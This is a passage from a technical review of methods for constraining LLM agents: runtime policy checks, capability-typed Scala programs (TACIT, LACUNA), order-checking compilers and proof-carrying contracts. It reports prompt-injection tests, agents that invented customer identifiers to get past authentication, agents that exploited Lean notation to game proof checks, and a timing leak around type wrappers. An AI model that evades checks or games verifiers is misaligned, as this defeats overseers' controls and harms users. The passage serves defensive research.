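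Checks on a rule's form catch few errors in its meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier, but a model turns it into a well-formed rule that grants access to the whole record. In an earlier experiment, a group that included two of the same researchers planted errors of meaning in correct rule sets, and five structural tests caught 9.2% of the errors.

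Several groups have measured how often models translate plain-language policies correctly.

| Test | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Habib and colleagues: one sentence at a time | The rule has the same meaning as the sentence | 95.7% of 714 |
| Vatsa and colleagues: GPT-6-Luna writes the policy directly | The policy allows exactly the same requests as a reference policy | 66.0% of 200 |
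| Vatsa and colleagues: the same model within AutoCedar | The same | 89.0% of 200 |
| A 2023 system covered by Dantas and colleagues: rules about the order of events | The formula has the intended meaning | 44.4% to 86.1%, depending on how the system resolves ambiguity |

Much of the difference arises because one test scores individual sentences and the other scores whole policies. A policy usually contains many sentences, and one wrong rule can make the whole policy wrong. If errors were independent, a policy of 20 sentences, each with a 95.7% chance of being right, would be entirely right only about 42% of the time.

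A rule that allows too much may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, whereas employees complain when a rule refuses a legitimate payment. GPT-6-Luna used broad actions and generic resources when it wrote its own schema and policy for a set of healthcare requirements. The result could express 189 of 208 test requests but decided only 51 of those correctly.

AutoCedar tries to prevent such errors by dividing the work into small pieces. A language model proposes one condition for each requirement, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, sees that condition in plain English beside its source sentence. If the document doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar sends the question to the reviewer. It then combines the approved conditions into floors, which are sets of requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what the policy may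 allow. The model writes the final policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against the floors and ceilings and returns a counterexample if the policy violates one. When Vatsa and colleagues removed the rule against downloading embargoed tracks in the album example, the solver returned a case in which the producer downloads one.

Counterexamples like this could also help the people responsible for the rules, because concrete cases were the most effective aid in the studies of how people judge programs.

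Habib and colleagues translate each rule back into English and have a language model compare it with the original sentence. This comparison and five simple rule-based checks sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. If the reviewers corrected every error sent to them, five would remain in 714 sentences, and the 20-sentence policy would be entirely right about 87% of the time. Reviewers will miss some errors, so the real figure would be lower.

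The same objection applies to Progent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that malicious text could cause an update to loosen them. Progent requires approval before any expansion of what the rules allow takes effect. This protection depends on the approver's judgment, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people approve too readily when requests are frequent. Progent's requests are rarer, which may help, but Shi and colleagues also accept that a user who approves the wrong expansion can undo the protection.

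### After a refusal

A correct refusal doesn't finish the task, and what the agent does next affects both safety and usefulness. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses using VeriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 38.1% | 0% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 44.6% | 0% |
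| Explain the violation and let the agent make a new plan | 62.1% | 11.9% |
| Explain the violation and also block the tool call | 63.3% | 0% |

An explanation helped agents finish their work, but without a block some of them carried out the attack anyway.

When a check blocks an action, an agent may look for another way to reach its goal. Dantas and colleagues describe this in the customer-service study where checks stopped 94% of unsafe actions but agents rarely completed tasks both safely and correctly. When the checks blocked the legitimate route, agents made up customer identifiers to get past authentication. The study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has repeated it with the same measurements, so the size of the effect in current agents is unknown.

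The Agent-C system checks rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing a call, and steers the model towards a call that complies. According to a survey by Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C works one action at a time, and none of the 38 studies in the survey describes a system that replaces a whole unsafe plan with a safe one.

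The survey rates checking during execution as the most mature form of enforcement, but the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. One person originally selected the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed. Dantas and colleagues recommend that organisations test and review their rules as they would software, and measure both how many tasks agents complete safely and how many actions the checks block.

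They also recommend checking every identifier an agent supplies against a trusted record. None of the systems in the survey fully does this. The firm would add an invoice number to the payment call and refuse the call unless that number matches an unpaid invoice from the same supplier for the same amount. The rule would stop an agent from inventing an invoice or from paying Northgate Paper twice for the same invoice, which neither spending limit prevents.

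## Checking a whole program with types

Rules on single calls can miss a leak that takes two steps. Suppose the firm's agent may read the payroll folder, because it prepares payslips, and may email saved suppliers, because it handles their invoices. It then runs this:

```
text = read_file("payroll/march.txt")
send_email("accounts@northgate.example", text)
```

Each call satisfies its own rule, but together they send everyone's salary to a supplier. The problem is the data flow from the first call to the second. The checker could keep a history and block all email once the agent has read a salary, but that would also stop an ordinary reply to Northgate Paper later that day.

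If the agent writes both steps as one program, software can follow the data from one step to the other before either runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* with a compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Their system, TACIT, comes from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and has agents write their actions in Scala, a programming language Odersky created.

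### Types, side effects and capabilities

A type is a label for a kind of value, such as text or a whole number. Functions have types too. A function that takes text (String) and returns its length as a whole number (Int) has the type String -> Int. If a program passes a number to a function that needs text, the compiler rejects the program. A type check covers every possible input, not only the ones somebody tested.

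A side effect is anything a function does besides returning a result, such as writing to a file, sending an email or printing. A function without side effects is pure. A pure function can work out the average salary from the payroll file, but it can't send the figure anywhere.

In most languages, a function that counts the letters in a text has the same type as one that counts them and also emails the text to a stranger. Scala's experimental capture checking tells them apart by using capabilities. A program can write to a file only if it holds the capability for that file, and it cannot make one up. The compiler works out which capabilities each function might use and adds them to its type. Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* sets out the notation:

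| Type | What the function may do |
|---|---|
| String -> Int | Take text and return a number, with no capabilities |
| String ->{report} Int | The same, and also use the capability called report |
| String => Int | The same, and also use any capability |

The list in braces is conservative. It includes even a capability that the function uses only on a branch that never runs.

### A wrapper for secrets

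In TACIT, the contents of a classified file reach the agent's program inside a wrapper, whose type is Classified[String]. The program cannot take the text out. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's map operation, which applies the function to the text and wraps the result. The map operation accepts only pure functions. In this example, report is a file that the agent is allowed to write to:

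```
val salaries = readClassified("payroll/march.txt")

salaries.map(text => text.length)         // compiles
salaries.map(text => report.write(text))  // does not compile
```

The compiler rejects the last line in four steps:

1. It finds that the function uses report.
2. It adds report to the list of capabilities in the function's type.
3. It compares this type with the one that map requires, which has an empty list.
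4. The two don't match, so it returns an error and none of the program runs.

A function that emails or prints the text fails in the same way. The result of the first map is also wrapped, so even the length of the payroll file stays hidden from the agent. The program also can't choose between two emails based on whether a salary is above 5,000 euros, because the result of that check stays wrapped too.

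Some tasks need a language model to read the secret. TACIT treats the cloud-hosted model that writes the code as untrusted, but lets the program send wrapped text to a separate, trusted model on the firm's machines. That model's answer is also wrapped. When the program prints a wrapped value, the user's terminal shows the real text and the agent receives only "Classified(****)". The wrapper lasts between turns of a conversation, so the agent can shorten a summary from an earlier turn without seeing it.

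Odersky and colleagues' main example is an agent that compares confidential contracts and summarises what has changed. The model that writes the program never reads the contracts, so an instruction hidden in one of them cannot add a step to the program. The instruction could still mislead the trusted model that reads them and spoil the summary.

CaMeL, an earlier defence by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), tracks data while the program runs by attaching a label to each value and checking the labels when the program makes a call. Odersky and colleagues object that the labels disappear once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. They also point out that CaMeL's agents must use a subset of Python in which they cannot define their own functions, whereas TACIT's agents can use most of Scala.

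Types can also record where a value came from. The firm's payment function could accept only a value of type SavedPayee, which only a lookup in the bank's list can create. An account number copied from an invoice would be ordinary text, so a program that passed it straight to the payment function would not compile.

### Access that ends with the block

TACIT also limits how long a program can use a resource. The program asks for a folder at the start of a block of code, and its access ends with the block. An agent might try to get around this by returning a function that reads the file later:

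```
val later = requestFileSystem("invoices") {
  () => access("northgate.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The code after `() =>` becomes a function for later use instead of running inside the block, and the function's type includes the folder's capability. That capability exists only inside the block, so nothing outside can have a type that includes it, and the compiler rejects the program.

TACIT can check other limits only when the program runs. The program may build a file's path from several pieces of text, so when it tries to open the file, TACIT checks that the file is in the permitted folder. To access the network or run external commands, the program must list the hosts or commands it will use, and TACIT allows no others.

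### What has to be trusted

TACIT's guarantee doesn't depend on the model that writes the code, which may be working for an attacker. It does depend on four other components:

- the Scala compiler, including capture checking;
- TACIT's library, about 1,000 lines of code through which programs reach files, networks and other resources;
- the software that runs the compiled program;
- the trusted model, which must not carry text from one request over to the next.

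Somebody also has to mark the right folders as classified. If the firm doesn't mark the payroll folder, the agent receives that folder's contents as ordinary text.

Ordinary Scala lets programmers override the compiler, which would defeat the checks. For example, a type cast makes the compiler treat a value as having a different type, which can remove a capability from its record. Reflection lets a running program look up functions by name, including ones the compiler never checked. Scala's *Safe Mode* bans both from agents' code. It also bans library code unless that code obeys the same restrictions or a programmer has marked it as safe.

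The compiler doesn't verify that mark, so a careless programmer can introduce a security hole. But the firm can also put its own rules in the code it marks. Scala's documentation describes an email function that asks the user before it sends each message. The agent can call this function but not the mail system behind it. The firm could similarly put its spending limits inside its payment function.

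Safe mode does not prevent exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program partway through. An exception can leak information, for instance if its error message contains a salary. Exceptions are too common for types to track them all, so TACIT catches them when they occur.

Researchers have proved parts of the design correct. Odersky and colleagues cite computer-checked proofs for the basic type system but say that safe mode still needs one. Two papers from July 2026 add proofs checked with the proof checker Lean. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) proves type safety for a version that can sort capabilities by kind. *System Capybara* (2026) proves that programs passing its checks perform only authorised operations. These proofs cover small mathematical models of the language, so a bug in the real compiler could still cause it to accept an unsafe program.

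The compiler is also new. Odersky and colleagues describe Scala 3 as the only production-ready language with this kind of tracking, but Scala's documentation calls capture checking "highly experimental and unstable". Safe mode was available only in nightly builds, the compiler's unfinished test versions, when VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* described it.

### Tests with and without the wrapper

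To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user's own request was the attack. Five of these requests asked for secrets outright, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as ordinary text. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

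| Model | Trials | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 hostile requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 hostile requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Sonnet leaked nothing in the 120 injection trials even without the wrapper, so the experiment provides little evidence that types protect a well-trained model from injections. Sonnet's whole improvement comes from two of the 11 hostile requests, both of which used a pretext. MiniMax leaked secrets in three injection trials and eight hostile requests.

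A true leak rate as high as 2% could still produce perfect scores in 131 trials. The compiler's rule is a stronger reason to expect no leaks, because it also applies to attacks that nobody has tried. The trials mainly tested whether the software enforces that rule correctly.

The wrapper keeps secrets from the agent and the company that hosts its model, and the hostile requests test only that protection. TACIT shows wrapped text on the user's terminal, so an impostor sitting there might still be able to read the secrets.

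Agents could still do useful work with secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report. In the injection trials, Sonnet completed 99.2% of tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be an artefact of their setup, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

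They also adapted TACIT to AgentDojo and ran it with two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. An attack succeeded in one of 1,926 trials, and CaMeL also had one successful attack. In the successful TACIT trial, an attacker had planted praise for one hotel in the reviews of another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the mention of the praised hotel as a successful attack.

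Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion rate as comparable to CaMeL's, which is generous given the results with o4-mini-high. With that model, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, while CaMeL completed 81.4% and 68.6%. With Gemini the rates were much closer, except on travel tasks, where TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%.

The wrapper may have protected the banking tasks less than these results suggest. The function for sending money lists no capability, so a program can apparently call it from inside map and pay whatever account a wrapped bill contains. An agent has to do something like this to pay a bill it cannot read. The main protection in these tasks was probably that the model writing the program never read the attacker's text. The firm would still need its list of saved payees to guard against an invoice with an altered account number.

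### The cost of writing typed programs

A safe language is of little use if agents can't write it. Models have seen little Scala with capture checking in training. Odersky and colleagues compared typed programs with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, where agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop.

| Model | Airline: tool calls | Airline: typed programs | Shop: tool calls | Shop: typed programs |
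|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Typed programs did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from writing actions as programs rather than from the types, since the test introduced both at once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults to repair, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, or about five fewer repairs. Odersky and colleagues attribute the drop to agents' reliance on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

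The compiler rejected few programs. On τ²-bench, 0.32% to 7.93% needed another attempt, depending on the model and task, and those averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Common causes were ordinary mistakes, such as mishandling a dollar sign in text. Checking a program took less than a second. *What's in the Box* (2025) found that capture checking took up less than 15% of the compile time for Scala's standard library.

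A firm would also have to describe its own tools in Scala. The descriptions for the airline and the shop were each a few hundred lines long, about the same length as the ones they replaced.

### What types leave open

Types restrict which resources a program can use, but they don't ensure that it uses them as the user wanted. For example, TACIT would let the agent summarise last year's contract instead of this year's.

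Information can also leak through timing. A pure function could run for a second if a salary is above 5,000 euros and finish at once if it isn't. An agent that measures the delay learns whether the salary is above that amount, and it could run similar functions to learn more. TACIT does not try to prevent this.

The type checks also don't apply inside external commands. If the agent is allowed to start another program, that program can do whatever the operating system permits, so Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a short list of commands and running them in a sandbox.

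### Fixing the limits in the surrounding code

With TACIT, an agent sends complete pieces of code to be checked and run. A later system from the same group puts the model's code inside a program that a person has written. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a programmer leave a gap and describe what belongs there:

```
val due: Double = agent("add up Northgate's unpaid invoices")
```

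When the program reaches this line, the model receives the request, the surrounding code and the type of result the gap needs, here a number (Double). It writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks that code as if the programmer had typed it there. If the code passes, it runs. Otherwise the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

The model's code can use only the functions and capabilities that the surrounding code makes available in the gap. In the gap above, the programmer could allow access to the invoices but not to the network. A later gap could have the payment function but no access to the invoice folder. An injected instruction might change what the model tries to do, but it cannot give the gap another capability.

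The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If the model's code marks the invoices as paid and then returns a sentence instead of a number, the compiler rejects all of it because of that type error, and no invoice changes. A monitor that checks calls one at a time could have stopped the program after it had altered some records. LACUNA doesn't undo work when an error appears only during the run, such as a lost connection to the bank.

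LACUNA also relaxes a restriction in TACIT, where the untrusted model must write each function passed to map without seeing the secret. In LACUNA, that function can contain another gap for a trusted local model, which reads the secret and then writes code suited to it. This code must also be pure.

The compiler behaved as intended on about 400 test cases, some valid and some faulty. The results for whole agents are weaker. On 392 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point gap is large, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls.

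The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code on the shop tasks. It rejected 89% of Gemini's code on the telecom tasks, so Gemini made no progress on most turns there. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's code, and two-thirds of the questions needed no retry.

TACIT's agents did better with typed programs on the same benchmark, but the TACIT and LACUNA experiments used different models. LACUNA also replaces more of the agent's usual loop, so its lower scores may not come from type checking. It is therefore unclear how much typed programs reduce performance, and the effect probably depends on how well a model writes Scala.

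On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons, but eight attacks succeeded against it in 1,898 trials, compared with one against TACIT. Zhao and colleagues explain that LACUNA's protection depends on how tightly the programmer limits each gap's access. If a task requires a payment function, an attacker may still persuade the model to misuse it.

### Checking the order of operations

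A list of permitted capabilities doesn't determine the order in which a program uses them. If the firm wants its agent to ask for approval before paying, a program that pays first and asks afterwards uses the same two operations as one that does it properly. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, designed a language whose compiler checks the order too. In their notation, the firm's rule could be:

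```
spec ApprovedPayment = Approval.request >> Bank.pay
```

The compiler works out every sequence of operations that a program could request, including sequences that break off partway. If A is this set and P is the set of sequences the rule permits, the program is safe when

A ⊆ P

If every complete run would break the rule, the compiler rejects the program. If only some runs would, it leaves a monitor in place to stop the program before the first forbidden request.

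| Program | Possible complete sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then pay if the user agrees | Ask; or ask, pay | Proved safe |
| Pay, then ask | Pay, ask | Rejected |
| Pay without asking if the invoice is under 100 euros, otherwise do nothing | Nothing; or pay | Runs with a monitor, which would block the payment |

The rule requires only that the program ask for approval at some point before its first payment. A program could ask once and then make a hundred payments without breaking the rule, even if the user said no. Tan and colleagues use an ordinary condition in the program to check the user's answer. They also rely on the software that carries out each operation to confirm that the user agreed to that particular one. The firm would need to enforce its spending limits in that software too.

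Order rules are most useful when one agent hands work to another. Tan and colleagues cite a bug in Goose, an open-source coding agent, in which the main agent had to ask before using sensitive tools, but an agent it started did not. ETAS includes in its check the operations of every agent and function that a program calls, so handing the payment to another agent would not get around the rule.

It also counts operations that a test run only simulates. Otherwise a program could pass its checks with a simulated bank and then make an unapproved payment when the firm connects the real one.

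ETAS can require approval before an agent sends an email, but it does not track data as TACIT does, so it cannot distinguish an email that contains a salary from one that doesn't.

The safety tests were small. In ten scripted runs of a coding agent's file-reading component, four finished normally and six stopped where they should have. The compiler accepted two valid sample programs and rejected four altered ones. No live model tried to get around the rules, so these tests show only that the checks work on simple cases. Tan and colleagues also prove that a program's requests always follow its order rules, provided every operation passes through ETAS.

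## Requiring a proof with each action

A compiler can enforce only properties it can verify on its own. TACIT and ETAS therefore reject or monitor some programs that are safe for reasons their type systems cannot express. An agent could instead send a proof that its action is safe, and the software in front of the tool would only have to check the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which deals with outside programs that run inside an operating system or another trusted program, where a fault can corrupt everything around it. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. There are four steps:

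1. The supplier runs a fixed procedure that turns the program and the policy into one logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
2. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
3. The recipient computes the formula again from the program it received, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof passes, the recipient can run the program as often as it likes with no further checks.

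A short payment program shows why finding a proof can be much harder than checking one:

```
left = 1000
for invoice in invoices:
    if invoice.amount <= left:
        pay(invoice)
        left = left - invoice.amount
```

Proving that this program never spends more than 1,000 euros requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that the amount paid plus the amount left equals 1,000 euros, and the amount left is never negative. No method finds a suitable invariant for every program, so finding one can take ingenuity or a long search.

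Checking the invariant is mechanical. It is true at the start, when the program has paid 0 and has 1,000 left. Each payment is no larger than the amount left, and the program subtracts it from that amount and adds it to the sum paid. The sum paid therefore never exceeds 1,000.

The recipient doesn't need to know who or what found the proof, because a wrong proof fails the check. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe. The recipient only has to trust its own policy and the checking software. According to Necula, a simple version of the central checker takes a couple of pages of code.

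Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the system had to do it only once. Generating the proofs was the main practical difficulty. Necula doubted that proving finished code safe would scale to programs of realistic size, and thought it more promising to have compilers produce a proof as they translate the code.

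### A contract for one agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to each tool call an agent makes. The agent can plan freely and revise its plan after each result, but every call must come with a proof that it respects an agreed contract. Software called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message.

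In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- spending commitments, including fees, total at most 2,000 euros;
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10;
- the passport goes only to the designated consulate.

The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. Once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted, the Airlock pays the agency without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

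Each tool comes with a model of what it could do. The model D(i, s, s′) holds if a call with input i, starting from state s, could lead to state s′. A state is a set of records, such as the bookings and the total committed so far. The model has to include states partway through a call as well as the final result. In a simple model of a 900-euro booking, the records either stay as they were or gain the booking and 900 euros of spending.

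From the clauses C and the tool's model, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation. If v is what the agent can see, the obligation is that for every state s that looks like v and satisfies C:

(∃ s′ . D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀ s′ . D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

The first half requires the model to allow at least one outcome, and the second requires that all allowed outcomes satisfy the clauses. Without the first half, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass, because "every outcome is acceptable" is trivially true when there are no outcomes.

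This is a weakest precondition, a concept the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975. It is the least demanding condition on the starting state that still guarantees the result. Any safe rule based on the same view and models must reject every call whose obligation is false.

The obligation covers things the agent can't see or control, so it can be strict. Suppose the small firm's agent must never overdraw an account that holds 700 euros, and the owner can withdraw up to 300 euros by card at any moment. A payment of 480 euros could leave the account 80 euros short, so the agent can't prove it safe, even if the owner has no plans to use the card. If the card limit were 200 euros, at least 20 euros would remain, and the agent could prove the payment safe.

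Finding a proof also takes time, during which prices change and messages arrive. Meanwhile, the Airlock keeps running its own control routine, which monitors the state and can close the contract. The agent specifies how many rounds of this routine its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state those rounds could lead to. If the rounds run out first, the request expires.

The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove, because an agent could otherwise prove something easier. In Lean, which the researchers use, a few lines of notation can redefine a difficult statement to mean "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents exploited changes of notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. The SafeVerify script guards against similar tricks, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. It compares a submitted file with the intended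 specification and looks for extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

### Three requests under the travel contract

The paper follows the agency's agent through a session that starts with no bookings. The agent is self-interested, and one of the emails it reads contains a prompt injection.

| Request | What the clauses require | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Aurora for night 1 at 900 euros | The recorded rating is 8, and spending stays at 0 or rises to 900 | Accept |
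| Book Hotel Belvedere for night 1 at 260 euros | The hotel has no recorded rating | Refuse |
| Send the passport to x@visa.io | The address does not belong to the consulate | Refuse |

The agent tries the Belvedere first because the hotel pays the agency a commission. After the refusal, it asks for a rating and gets 5 out of 10. It asks again, but the Airlock returns the recorded answer. The request to send the passport comes from the prompt injection. The Airlock refuses both requests because the statements the agent would have to prove are false. It doesn't detect the commission or the injection.

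After the Aurora booking, 1,100 euros of the 2,000-euro budget remain. Two more nights at 500 euros each would bring the total to 1,900, so the agent could prove both bookings safe. If the second night cost 500 euros and the third 650, the total would be 2,050 and the third booking would fail. The agent also requests its fee early, and the Airlock blocks the request until the consulate grants the visa.

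### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns the real world as well as the records. Write w(τ) for the state of the world at time τ, and Safe for the protection the parties have specified, such as never spending more than 2,000 euros. If the contract starts, then

Safe(w(τ)) for every τ from the start until the contract closes

This holds for every agent, including a malicious one, and for any sequence of requests and proofs. It depends on seven assumptions.

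| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true | A bug in the checker lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state the tool can lead to | A booking adds a fee to the records that its model leaves out |
| Start and control | The control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls | The routine waits too long and the deadline passes |
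| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call it checked | Another program changes the recipient after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain a true description of the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records still show as held |
| Adequacy | Any world that fits compliant records is safe | The clauses leave out something the parties need |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own access to the mailbox |

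The proof goes step by step. The control routine starts the contract with the clauses true. Each accepted call keeps them true while it runs, so they are still true when the next call starts. Fidelity and adequacy then extend the result from the records to the world. None of the assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, and isolation, which a later section covers, means that the parties can establish coverage and fidelity by studying the tools without any agent present.

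The theorem also guarantees that the agency gets its fee only if the trip is booked and the visa granted when the payment starts, and that either the payment or the closing procedure begins by the deadline. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will manage to arrange a trip.

Ciliberto and colleagues mechanised the system in Lean 4, meaning they wrote it in a form that lets a computer check the proofs. Their public repository contains the definitions, the checked proofs and the assumptions behind each one. It also lists the mechanised results, which the paper does not. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a booking service behaves as its model describes.

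### How this differs from a rule set

Whoever writes a rule set must ensure that no permitted call or series of calls can lead to harm, without blocking too much useful work. With a contract, the parties specify what must stay true, and the Airlock derives the condition for each call.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that caps each night at 600 euros. Three nights cost at most 1,800 euros, which is within budget. But the rule would also block a 900-euro night at the Aurora, even if the other two nights cost 500 each and the trip came to 1,900.

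This example makes rule sets look worse than they are, because a rule with a running total, like the one for the firm's daily payments, would allow the same trip. The paper accepts that a rule engine can enforce the exact condition if someone has derived it and software can decide whether it holds. In the travel contract, the condition is easy to derive and easy for software to decide.

The advantage is clearer when the right condition is less obvious. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the bill so far is 700, and stopping the jobs can take half an hour. A rule that looks only at the bill would let the agent start more jobs. The clause instead reserves enough money to shut everything down:

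b + rh ≤ B

Here b is the bill, r the highest hourly charge of the running jobs, h the hours needed to stop them and B the budget. If new jobs raise the hourly charge to 400 euros, the bill could reach 700 + 200 = 900 before everything stops, which is within the budget. At 700 euros an hour it could reach 1,050, so the Airlock refuses. (These sums ignore the short time it takes to start the jobs.)

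For some contracts, no procedure can decide every obligation, for the same reason that Rice's theorem applies to programs. Any automatic rule that never accepts an unsafe call must therefore refuse some safe ones. The Airlock can still accept such a call if the agent finds a proof for that call.

Somebody has to describe every effect each tool can have, including anything outsiders might change during the call, although the parties don't have to list forbidden calls. Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging tools, models and proofs as reusable modules, so that one payment module, for instance, could serve contracts with different budgets. Combining modules requires a further check that they don't interfere with each other. A firm that only wants to cap payments would probably find this more work than its four-line rule.

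### When the model of a tool is wrong

Suppose the agent's bookings bring the recorded total to 1,980 euros, and the booking service then charges a 45-euro fee that its model omits. The family has spent 2,025 euros, although every proof was correct. If the fee appears in the records, coverage has failed. If it doesn't, the records are no longer true and fidelity has failed. In either case, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

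Ciliberto and colleagues suggest paying in a way that makes the model true. For each purchase, the Airlock issues a payment instruction with a maximum amount, such as a virtual card that works once. It records that maximum as spent before it contacts the payment provider, because the provider may charge the account before any reply comes back. If r is the recorded maximum, u the limit the provider has set and a the amount actually charged, then for each instruction

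a ≤ u ≤ r

Adding these up shows that the total charged can't exceed the total recorded, and the clause limits the total recorded to 2,000 euros. The provider declines the 45-euro fee if it would push the charge for that booking over its maximum. If the agent retries after a lost connection, it reuses the same instruction, so the provider doesn't pay twice.

This works well for money, because the family no longer has to know the fees of every hotel and booking site. But it must rely on the payment provider to enforce its limits. If the provider lets charges slightly exceed a limit, the Airlock has to record the limit plus that tolerance.

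Other facts are harder to control. A genuine confirmation proves that the booking service sent it, but the hotel may still cancel. The contract can require the reservation to be valid until a stated date, but the guarantee then depends on the hotel honoring it. The paper recommends listing every such dependency before signing, naming who is responsible for it and agreeing what happens if it fails. Deposits or insurance could compensate the family for a failure, but they wouldn't rule one out.

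Errors of this kind have occurred in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study that traced failures in formally verified distributed systems to faulty specifications and to unverified components around the proven code.

### When a clause is wrong or needs judgement

A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could then prove every call correct and collect its fee even if the dates made the trip impossible. The paper's example has a similar gap. Its formal goal requires a visa and a booking for each of the three nights, but doesn't specify a town. Bookings in the wrong town would satisfy it unless the hotel ratings or the booking tool take location into account.

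As with VeriGuard, a successful proof doesn't show that the clauses express what the family wanted. Any mismatch is more dangerous with a capable agent, because an agent that looks for the best deal the clauses allow may choose one the family wouldn't want.

The proposed remedy is a formaliser, an AI agent that drafts the clauses, explains them in ordinary language and looks for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but would surprise the parties. For example, it might show the family a trip whose flight lands after the hotel booking ends. The approach is promising because concrete examples also helped people judge programs, but Ciliberto and colleagues haven't tested it.

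Some clauses depend on judgement. No formula can settle whether a hotel is pleasant, so the family and the agency agree in advance on a model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The proof then shows only that the recorded rating is at least 7. The hotel may still not be good, since it could write its description to get a higher rating from the model.

Recording the rating stops the agent from repeating the same question to get a better answer. But the Airlock reuses a rating only when the hotel and the evidence are the same. If the agent could submit new photos each time, and a poor hotel had a 10% chance of passing on each independent attempt, the hotel would have about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Ciliberto and colleagues advise the parties to fix which evidence the model sees, limit repeated attempts and test the model on misleading examples.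 These precautions make manipulation harder, but such a clause is only as reliable as the model that gives the rating.

### Can agents find the proofs?

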